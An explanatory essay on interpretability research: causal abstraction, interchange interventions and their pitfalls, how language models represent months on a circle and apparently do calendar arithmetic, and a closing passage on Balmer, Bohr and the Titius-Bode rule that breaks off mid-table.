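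The last step is to look for what stays constant. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm remained fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. They also cite work in which individual features varied between sparse autoencoders trained independently on the same kind of activations, but the subspaces those features occupied were reproducible. A list of components may therefore describe only one network, even when the algorithm they implement is more general.

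### Matching a network to an algorithm

With causal abstraction, a claim about causal roles becomes precise enough to test. It requires an algorithm whose variables people can understand and a map that links each variable to part of the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

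Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes an intermediate sum, S = x + y, and then adds z. The researcher suspects that a certain group of neurons holds S, and tests this with an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network and the algorithm on a base input, (1, 2, 3). Both give 6.
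2. Run them on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the intermediate values. In the algorithm, S is 9. In the network, the researcher records the activations of the chosen neurons.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input again, but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the base input again, with the chosen neurons set to their recorded activations, and check whether it also gives 12.

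This is ordinary patching, except that the algorithm specifies the result in advance. One correct result still proves little. Every number in this source is three larger than its counterpart in the base, so an algorithm that began by adding any other pair would also give 12. A different source, such as (4, 6, 9), separates the hypotheses:

| What the chosen neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
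|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = interventions on which network and algorithm agree / interventions tested.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat this score as a measure of how closely the algorithm approximates the network. If the base and the source are always the same input, the score reduces to ordinary task accuracy.

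A match tells researchers more than a probe would, because a probe can find z in the chosen neurons even if the network doesn't get z from them. If the output after the patch always uses the base input's z, the network isn't getting z from those neurons. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to a hard test of logical inference between sentences. A BERT-based network got 88% of the answers right, and its activations partly matched a tree-shaped algorithm for the task. An older kind of network got only 46% right and showed no such structure.

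A variable may lie along directions involving many neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search. This method rotates the activations so that the variable occupies a few coordinates, replaces those coordinates with the source's, and rotates everything back. It learns the rotation by repeatedly adjusting it to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

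Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, also used the sum of three numbers as a test on a real language model. They trained the 12-layer GPT-2 small until it perfectly added three numbers, x, y and z, each between 1 and 10. They then searched each layer for a 256-dimensional subspace that could represent a given variable. Up to layer 4, they could locate x, y and z separately, so the model had apparently not begun to add. At layer 11, they could locate only the total. In the layers between, every partial sum fitted some interventions but not others, and x + y fitted best.

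The total scored perfectly at every layer, including those where nothing had yet been added. An algorithm whose only variable is the total places few constraints on the network. If a subspace carries enough information about all three numbers to determine the answer, replacing it replaces the answer, whether or not the model has done any addition. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off between how specific a hypothesis is about a network's structure and how accurately it fits. They propose combining algorithms, so that a layer can match different algorithms on different inputs, and reporting how many inputs receive an explanation with real internal structure.

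### When the map does the work

A rotation is a simple kind of map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
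- Two different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer, so no layer loses information.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, arranged in a suitable order, to give every variable of the algorithm its own place.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem concerns interventions that use values actual inputs can produce, the kind researchers normally test. Roughly, since no layer loses information, a complicated enough map can recover the whole input from an activation and calculate any variable the algorithm uses. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map has then carried out the algorithm, and the later layers merely respond to the activation it supplies.

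Most of the conditions seem mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely lose no information, if we ignore rounding error. The condition on outputs can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly all of their outputs.

The experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. In one, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and used small reversible neural networks as maps. With random weights, models of every size reached 100% interchange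 intervention accuracy. The two smallest models, which never learn the task, fitted the algorithm less well after training than before.

The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map fitted the model almost perfectly from the start. Accuracy with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. In a second task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects shared the same relation, with the objects matching in both pairs or differing in both. With linear maps, the task's intermediate variables seemed to become hard to find in the third layer. With nonlinear maps this pattern disappeared, and even random networks scored over 80%.

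In practice, an algorithm that only copied the first object did not fit. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear maps were too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Still, the experiments show that a high score can come from the map instead of the network, much as a powerful probe can learn a task from its labels.

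### A patch that opens a new path

Even a single direction can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. Its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output therefore comes entirely from the third neuron. The first varies with the input but cannot affect the output, because its weight is 0. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

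Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the first two neurons equally. The two activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Their projections differ by about 2.83, and adding 2.83 times the direction changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2×2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third neuron. The projections differ only because of the first neuron, which has no effect on the output. The patch changes the output by activating the second neuron, which is normally inactive.

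Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on a similar task about who gives something to whom. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged unimportant for the task. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's average preference for the correct name, but the effect fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. Patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. For comparison, removing the corresponding part of a direction in the residual stream reduced its effect from 140.7% to 127.5%, where anything above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

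One could object that the MLP layer does carry the information, along two directions whose effects normally cancel. This is a reasonable description of the three-neuron network, since choosing different axes would make the misleading direction the carrier and the third neuron part of the mixture. In a real model, the new axes would have to mix separate components. Makelov and colleagues also consider it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs of directions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a critical reply to their argument in 2024.

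### Many explanations of one small network

Both problems involve searching for a direction or a map among a vast number of possibilities. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether checking every candidate would leave a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, and searched for explanations in the form of logic gates.

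A network can compute exclusive-or in several ways. It can check whether at least one input is 1 and then exclude the case where both are. Or it can check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either. An explanation should identify which method the network uses and where.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute exclusive-or on their own, and then for logic gates that fitted the neurons in each circuit. Many circuits made no errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also worked in the opposite direction, from two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each in more than one place in the network.

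They call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. I think "incompatible" is too strong for some of these cases. If two parts of the network can each compute exclusive-or alone, a full explanation may include both, as in cases of overdetermination. But including both doesn't resolve the conflict when two different algorithms fit the same neurons equally well.

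### What would rule out a wrong explanation?

The most direct answer to the theorem is to restrict the map. A linear map can't calculate exclusive-or from its two inputs, for example, so the network must already have done more of the computation. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they say, researchers may have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Restricting the map makes the conclusion depend on an assumption about how the network stores information, which is often what researchers want to discover. It also doesn't solve the other problems. The misleading direction in GPT-2 was linear, and Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms only to groups of whole neurons, which is stricter than allowing any linear map.

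Testing on new inputs is a good way to catch maps that have memorised their training examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex maps that had looked perfect scored poorly. The new inputs have to differ in a relevant way, since these maps had scored well on unseen examples when the training and test names overlapped. This test can't help with exclusive-or, because there are only four possible inputs and every explanation already fits them.

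Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, then make predictions about intermediate quantities, including where and when an intervention should have an effect, what should change, and what should stay the same. These predictions address the gap between knowing that a component matters and knowing what it does, as in the two review classifiers. They can also expose self-repair and dormant paths. In the three-neuron network, the misleading patch produces exactly the right output, but it changes the second neuron, which is normally always 0, to 2. Makelov and colleagues saw a similar sign in GPT-2, where the patch pushed the MLP layer's output outside its normal range.

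In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) include a related requirement in their definition of an explanation. The account of each component must contain enough detail to reconstruct what that component computes, to within a chosen tolerance. Calling a component "a mathematical function" would be true but would fail this test. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest. This preference could reduce the number of rival accounts of the exclusive-or network, though two may be equally short. They acknowledge that it also depends on the reader, because a description that is simple for one person may not be for another.

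Another response is to stop expecting a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one thing when they serve different purposes or describe it at different levels. An algorithm and a diagram of neurons can both be correct accounts of the same network. But the rival accounts of the exclusive-or network share a purpose and a level, so this doesn't reconcile them. For such cases, Méloux and colleagues suggest a pragmatic standard, that an explanation need only let people predict or control the network's behaviour. Several circuits could meet that standard, and an engineer wouldn't need to choose between them.

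Researchers who accept several explanations can't extend that tolerance to the result with unrestricted maps. If the same algorithm fits a trained model and a random one equally well, we learn nothing from the fit about what training achieved. They therefore still need to restrict the map or test it on new kinds of input. They can also follow Hu and colleagues' advice to look for what stays the same across networks. If separately trained networks implement the same algorithm in different neurons, the algorithm better explains what they have in common, though someone who wants to repair one particular network will still need to know which neurons it uses.

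## Why do the months lie on a circle, and does the model calculate with it?

In several language models, the activations for the months of the year form a circle in calendar order. One group of researchers discovered the circle, another worked out how ordinary text could produce it, and a third traced how the open model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model does not seem to calculate the answer by moving six steps around the circle, as people do with the hand of a clock.

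### How the circles turned up

Many researchers had assumed that language models represent each concept along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for exceptions in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

They used sparse autoencoders, whose training discourages rebuilding an activation from many features at once. To rebuild a circle from only two features, an autoencoder would need both of them for almost every point. It does better with many features that each point to a different part of the circle. These features share a plane, so neighbouring ones have similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore searched in three steps:

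1. Group the features whose directions are similar.
2. Rebuild the activations from one group at a time.
3. Plot the result along its principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most, and look for a shape.

In GPT-2, one group of features represented the weekdays in a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Mistral also had circles for the weekdays and months.

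A two-dimensional plot doesn't prove that a representation is two-dimensional, because one can plot any two unrelated features against each other. Engels and colleagues call a representation irreducible if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, but a circle doesn't, because knowing a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions. Engels and colleagues tried every rotation of the weekday representation in GPT-2 and found that the two coordinates always shared at least 0.95 bits of information.

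They then scored 1,000 groups of features for irreducibility. The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They don't know whether the other high-scoring groups represent something they failed to recognise.

### Moving a month around the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". There were 144 questions about months and 49 about weekdays:

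| Model | Months, correct | Weekdays, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 143 of 144 | 29 of 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 125 of 144 | 31 of 49 |
| GPT-2 | 10 of 144 | 8 of 49 |

GPT-2 represents the months on a circle, but it did no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic with them, so the circle alone is not enough for that task.

In the other two models, they intervened on the activation at the token that names the month. They fitted a linear probe that assigns month number m to the point (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)). Then they replaced the activation's two coordinates on the circle with those of a different month, say November instead of August, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts so that no other trace of August could interfere.

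In the early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about November. Two coordinates out of thousands were therefore nearly enough to specify the month in the question. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, because by then the model had copied the month to the last token of the prompt.

Engels and colleagues also tested points inside and outside the circle, where no weekday normally lies. Mistral's answers depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. Phrases about times between two days also fell in sensible places. For example, "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than "Monday" did.

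The probe used labels to find its circle, but the autoencoder had found one without them. At layer 8 of Mistral, interventions with the autoencoder's plane were slightly weaker than with the probe. The original answer's score minus the new answer's averaged −2.01 for the autoencoder and −2.58 for the probe, where a lower number means a stronger preference for the new answer. When the researchers applied both to layer 6, the probe from layer 8 no longer worked (0.03), but the autoencoder's plane still did (−2.32). The autoencoder's results make it less likely that the circle is a product of the labels.

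### From word counts to a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why such circles form. Its theory concerns word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. Algorithms such as word2vec learn these embeddings only from how often words occur near one another.

Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability of finding words i and j close together. The relevant quantity is

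M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)).

M_ij is 0 if words i and j occur together as often as chance would predict, and −2 if they never do. If they occur together twice as often as chance, it is 2(2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. Earlier work by some of the same authors showed that training makes the dot product of any two words' embeddings approximately equal to M_ij, as far as the number of dimensions allows. The geometry of the embeddings therefore follows from the matrix M.

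Now suppose that M_ij for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February would then have the same value as November and December. As an example, let the value be exp(−d/3), where d is the number of months between them by the shorter way round the year:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value c(d) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

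January's row of the matrix starts 1, 0.72, 0.51, falls to 0.14 at July and rises again to 0.72 at December. February's row has the same numbers, shifted one place to the right. A matrix built this way is called circulant.

We compute the embeddings from the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a list of twelve numbers, one per month. Multiplying the list by the matrix scales every number by the same constant, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every month's embedding.

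Let us try a wave that completes k cycles a year, v(m) = cos(2πkm/12). When we multiply it by the row for month m, the two months at distance d contribute

c(d) × [cos(2πk(m + d)/12) + cos(2πk(m − d)/12)] = 2c(d) cos(2πkd/12) × cos(2πkm/12).

The last factor is v(m) again. This is true at every distance, so the whole product is v(m) times the constant

λ_k = c(0) + 2 × [c(1) cos(2πk/12) + … + c(5) cos(10πk/12)] + c(6) cos(πk).

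So the cosine wave is an eigenvector and λ_k is its eigenvalue. The same steps work for a sine wave, which has the same eigenvalue. For one cycle a year, the sum is 1 + 2 × (0.72×0.87 + 0.51×0.5 − 0.26×0.5 − 0.19×0.87) − 0.14, or about 2.03. The other eigenvalues follow in the same way:

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Eigenvectors | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.24 | 1 (constant) | removed |
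| 1 | 2.03 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 2 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2 | 6% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 1 | 2% |

The largest eigenvalue belongs to a constant, which gives all twelve months the same coordinate. Researchers normally subtract the average before they plot embeddings, which removes this constant. The largest remaining pair of eigenvalues gives month m the coordinates 0.58 cos(30°×m) and 0.58 sin(30°×m). These are twelve points on a circle, 30° apart and in calendar order.

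The next pair of coordinates completes two cycles a year, so January and July fall on the same point in its plane. Adding one of these coordinates to the circle as a third dimension bends it into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle crisp.

The symmetry guarantees only that the coordinates are sines and cosines. The once-a-year pair dominates because c(d) falls steadily as months get further apart. If months half a year apart appeared together especially often in text, the twice-a-year pair might dominate instead, and January would lie beside July.

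Karkada and colleagues use a slightly different function, which also includes longer routes around the circle, such as from April to the January after next. For many evenly spaced words, coordinates that complete more cycles always have a smaller amplitude. The amplitude for k cycles is proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσk)²), where σ describes how far the correlation reaches.

### Testing the explanation

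Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings on English Wikipedia, using 3.37 million articles and the 25,000 most common words. The months' values in M did depend mainly on the interval between the months, and fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew, except for each month's value with itself. That exception doesn't affect the geometry, because adding the same number along the diagonal raises every eigenvalue equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

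The embeddings formed the predicted circle. The researchers left May out when they calculated the principal components, because "may" is also a common verb, which shifts its embedding. Activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The month of the year is January" formed a similar circle.

The theory also covers concepts that don't repeat. Historical years form an open curve, with ripples from the faster waves. The curve has kinks at the two world wars, which writers mention so often that the symmetry breaks down around them. For US states, the strongest components vary slowly across the map. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line, which helps explain why a linear probe can recover dates and places from activations.

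Some of the predictions are approximate, describing the relative sizes of the components well but usually missing their absolute size. Gemma's activations also reflect how it splits text into tokens. It splits years into single digits, which makes 1735 and 1835 more similar than the theory suggests. For the states, Karkada and colleagues left out the strongest component in Gemma because it mostly indicated whether a state's name has two tokens.

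### Removing the months' own statistics

If the circle came only from how often the months occur together, it should disappear without that information. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the value for every pair of months in the matrix M to 0, as if these words occurred together only by chance, although they describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. They then calculated embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their dot products closely matched the erased values.

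The explanation is that other words also vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". Suppose that each such word has a season t_i when it is most common, and that its frequency rises and falls around t_i in the same way for every word. If the words otherwise occur independently, the extra co-occurrence of any two depends only on the gap between their seasons. The symmetry that the theory assumed for the months therefore follows from a simpler assumption about how word frequency varies over the year.

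In this model, the largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The months account for only 144 of the 625 million entries in M, so erasing those entries barely changes the main eigenvectors. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions also has to rely on patterns that many words share, whereas one with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the erased zeros.

To check this, Karkada and colleagues calculated embeddings for just the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without any information about pairs of months. The seasonal words were enough to recover the calendar order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough, because their use hardly varies with the season.

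### Chords and stars

Symmetries can produce shapes other than a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other groups. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the twelve ways of shifting the calendar. The paper proves that if M stays the same under a group's transformations, the embeddings' coordinates come from the group's irreducible representations, which are the smallest sets of matrices that combine in the same way as the transformations. For shifts of the calendar, these are the sines and cosines.

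Storan and colleagues first reproduced the result for months using a smaller collection of Wikipedia text. Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart in the first plane and 66° apart in the second. Perfect symmetry would give 30° and 60°.

Their new example is the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. Two operations turn these chords into one another: shifting all the notes by the same amount, and turning the chord upside down, which exchanges major and minor. If neither operation changes how chords occur together, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords. Bach's chords follow this symmetry only approximately. Averaging the values in M that exact symmetry would make equal preserves 82% of their variation.

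The predicted positions still matched the learned ones closely, with an average cosine of 0.98. The prediction uses averages from the same chorales, so the match mainly shows that the departures from symmetry are too small to distort the geometry much. The chord model ChordBERT gave a similar result (0.91), but the researchers estimated its statistics from the model's own activations, which is a weaker test.

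Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported that language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed this work and found that the representation also includes more complicated patterns called spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sines and cosines are to a circle. The patterns appeared in the expected order in five of the seven models they examined. Embeddings from four astronomy books showed the same structure more faintly, with an average cosine of 0.55 between each object's predicted and actual position.

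### What the proofs cover

The theorems apply to word embeddings that reproduce M, when the symmetry holds exactly and there are enough dimensions. Nobody has proved that a transformer trained to predict the next token must arrange its activations this way. The evidence for large models is that their activations look much like the predicted arrangement.

Karkada and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Earlier studies found that language models learn simple correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated ones, so later learning may build on the geometry that these correlations create. But a language model, unlike a fixed word embedding, also uses context. When the researchers gave Gemma the word "May" alone, its representation stayed out of place on the circle through all the layers. When the word appeared in a sentence that made clear it meant the month, the distortion faded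 from layer to layer. The theory doesn't describe how that happens.

The experiment with erased statistics comes closest to a causal test of the theory, but it used only word embeddings. A stronger test for language models would be to train two of them on texts that differ only in how seasonal words occur together and see whether the circle changes.

Word embeddings contain the same circle as language models, even though they don't calculate anything. So although some researchers had suggested that circular representations might help language models with calendar arithmetic, the theory undermines the argument that training produces the circle for this reason.

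### Adding on a circle

Small networks can learn to calculate with circles. In modular addition, the result returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, just as the months start again after December. In 2022, Ziming Liu and colleagues found that small networks trained only on this task represented the numbers as circles when they generalised well. Later work identified two methods these networks use to add, called the clock and the pizza.

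The clock algorithm adds angles. If each month takes up 30°, August is at 240° and six months is a turn of 180°. Together they make 420°, which is the same as 60°, or February. A network has only the coordinates of the two points, so it has to use the formula

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

and a similar one for the sine. These formulas require multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other.

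The pizza algorithm starts by adding the two points as arrows. The sum points halfway between them. For August and six, which give February, that direction is 210°. January and one also give February, but their sum points the opposite way, at 30°. Each answer therefore corresponds to a line through the centre, like two opposite slices of a pizza, and the network has to find which line the sum lies on. This fails if the two points are opposite each other, because the arrows cancel out. Using several circles with different numbers of cycles helps, since points that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

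These networks learn circles from training on modular addition and use them to add. The months also lie on a circle in a language model, but that circle could come from ordinary text without any arithmetic.

Language models also represent ordinary numbers with circles. On a circle of period 10, for instance, 4, 14 and 24 are in the same place, so the angle gives the last digit. If a number also moves along a line as it gets larger, the circle becomes a helix. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed that language models add ordinary numbers by applying the clock algorithm to a helix with several periods. (Researchers had earlier found another helix in GPT-2, in the vectors that mark each token's position.)

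### How Llama adds six months to August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and hours, as well as plain sums such as "6+8=". They conclude that the model answers calendar questions in two steps. To find the month six months after August, for example, it first adds 6 and 8, treating August as the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February.

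The model's mistakes gave a first hint that it doesn't calculate by rotating around a circle. When the number of the month plus the number of months to add was 12 or less, the model was always right. Its accuracy was 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for larger sums. A model that rotated around a circle should be as accurate on "four months after November" as on "four months after January". But this evidence depends on the question's wording. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, missed only one of Engels and colleagues' 144 questions, and 78 of those went past December.

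Interventions provide better evidence. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find subspaces at the last token that carried the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month independently of the number to add. For example, patching the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. Patching the month gave the expected result 93% of the time, and patching the number to add did so 98% of the time.

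Just after this MLP, the figure for the month was about 80 percentage points lower, and patching the answer as a whole had 85% accuracy. The two inputs therefore seem to combine in this MLP. Weekdays and hours showed the same pattern at the same layer. The results for plain sums were less clear because the two numbers were hard to separate even before the MLP.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the circle with the same kind of probe that Engels and colleagues had used. They found it at the token for the starting month in all the layers they examined. But at the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had emerged at layer 18. On its own, this result wouldn't rule out an earlier circle, since they searched only the five strongest principal components.

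### Fourteen or February?

To test directly whether the model adds, researchers patched its answer to a month question, such as "six months after August", into a plain sum. If the model has calculated 14 for the month question, it should then output "14" for the sum. If it has already moved around the circle to February, it should output something else.

The model output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, more than 60% of its outputs were either the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month. It also distinguished sums of 3 from sums of 15, which a position on a circle of twelve months can't do because both mean March. The extra 100 may appear because calendar questions never involve sums that large, so the patch doesn't specify the hundreds digit.

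The same patch helps explain the model's mistakes. The model often answers "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but patching shows that it had frequently calculated the right sum, 30. For month questions that it got wrong, the correct sum appeared in 63% of the interventions. In those cases, the model added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into a month.

Patching in the opposite direction also worked. Putting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, the patch had the expected effect at least 40% of the time. For months, it succeeded about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without it.

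### Circles of ten and 28 neurons

The sum itself lies on several circles. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums and found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The angles below, which are simple arithmetic, show how these differ from a circle of months:

| Sum | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 12 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144° | 72° | 36° | 60° |
| 4 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 120° |
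| 14 | 288° | 144° | 252° | 60° |

A sum of 2 and a sum of 14 fall at the same point on the months' circle but at different points on all the other circles. Sums of 4 and 14 fall at the same point on the circles of period 5 and 10 because they share a last digit, but they fall at different points on the circle of period 20.

When the researchers applied these probes to calendar questions, they found the same circles. They could also steer the model by changing the circles. For instance, setting them to the angles for 6 tended to make the model answer "June", whatever the question was. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the intervention largely failed on some questions. Later layers seem to use other information too.

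Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that write strongly to the subspace for plain sums. The table shows the model's accuracy after they removed these neurons, and after they removed all the others in the same MLP:

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
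| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain sums up to 100 + 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons can perform most of this MLP's function on these tasks without its other neurons. The model still answers some questions without the 28, so other parts must contribute.

Each neuron belongs to one of the periods and writes to the matching circle. Two of the neurons deal with whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gives more probability to the months just before and after the right answer, which have the wrong parity.

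A neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two readings of its input. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting month or hour, and the other on the number to add. For example, one neuron's first reading responds to hours that are multiples of five, and its second to additions of 1, 6, 11 and so on. The outputs of the neurons for each period add up to an arrow that points to the correct angle on that period's circle. The clock algorithm also multiplies a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other. Llama may therefore do something like clock arithmetic after all, but with periods suited to decimal numbers instead of the calendar.

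### What is still missing

Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 into February. This gap is important because that step accounts for the twelve-month cycle and seems to be where many mistakes arise. They also chose the cutoff for their 28 neurons by eye and suspect it excluded some with longer periods. They studied one model and only questions that count forward, so it is unclear whether "four months before July" works the same way.

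The results for weekdays are also harder to interpret. When the researchers patched weekday questions into sums, the results were four higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5. Steering gave the most consistent results when they counted Saturday as 0. They acknowledge they don't understand how the model numbers the days, though removing the 28 neurons does impair its answers.

### Do the two sets of interventions conflict?

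In a conference summary of their work, Engels and colleagues wrote, "Yes, the circle is causal!" The findings about Llama-3.1-8B don't contradict this. Engels and colleagues changed the month at its own token, before the model had added anything. In a problem that adds six months, changing August to November leads to May whether the model rotates six months around the circle or calculates 11 + 6 = 17, which also corresponds to May. The intervention therefore can't show which method the model uses.

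The experiments with unusual points leave the same ambiguity. Mistral's answers depended on the angle, but a model could use the angle either to rotate around the circle or to look up the month's number. The interventions do show that later layers use the circle to identify the month in the question. Engels and colleagues made a stronger claim, calling the circles "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks", but in Llama-3.1-8B the addition itself appears to use other circles.

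Different models may calculate differently. Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that the mechanism they found exists in other models. Patching Mistral's answers to calendar questions into plain sums could test this directly. If "six months after August" produced 14 there too, Mistral would be adding numbers rather than moving around the circle.

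## Can a regularity explain anything by itself?

In 1885, Johann Balmer, a mathematics teacher in Basel, published a formula for the light that hydrogen gives off. Glowing hydrogen emits only certain wavelengths, which appear as separate coloured lines when the light passes through a prism. Physicists had measured four of these lines precisely, and Balmer found that all four fitted

λ = 364.5 nm × m² / (m² − 4),

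with m equal to 3, 4, 5 and 6. For m = 3, the fraction is 9/5, which gives 656.1 nanometres. The measured wavelength of hydrogen's red line is 656.3.

Balmer also calculated a fifth line, for m = 7, at 396.9 nm. He knew of no such line, but a colleague told him that astronomers had already measured it and several more, and the formula fitted those too. Still, he couldn't say why hydrogen emits these wavelengths or where the 364.5 came from.

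Niels Bohr answered both questions with his 1913 model. In it, the electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, and its energy in orbit n is −13.6/n² electronvolts. When the electron drops to a lower orbit, the atom emits the difference in energy as light. Balmer's lines come from drops to the second orbit, which is why the formula contains a 4, or 2². A drop from the third orbit releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or 1.89 electronvolts, and light of that energy has a wavelength of 656 nm. Bohr calculated the formula's constant from the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant, and came within about 6% of the measured value.

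Bohr's model also covered cases that Balmer's formula didn't. If a nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's and only one electron, the energies are four times as large. Bohr used this to argue that some lines in starlight, which others had attributed to hydrogen, came from helium that had lost an electron. Laboratory experiments soon supported him.

### A rule that nobody explained

Other regularities never get an explanation like Bohr's. In 1766, Johann Titius published a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, which Johann Bode later made famous. If the Earth's distance is 1, the rule gives each planet's distance as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵏ, where k is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, and so on. Mercury's distance is just 0.4.

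| Body | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
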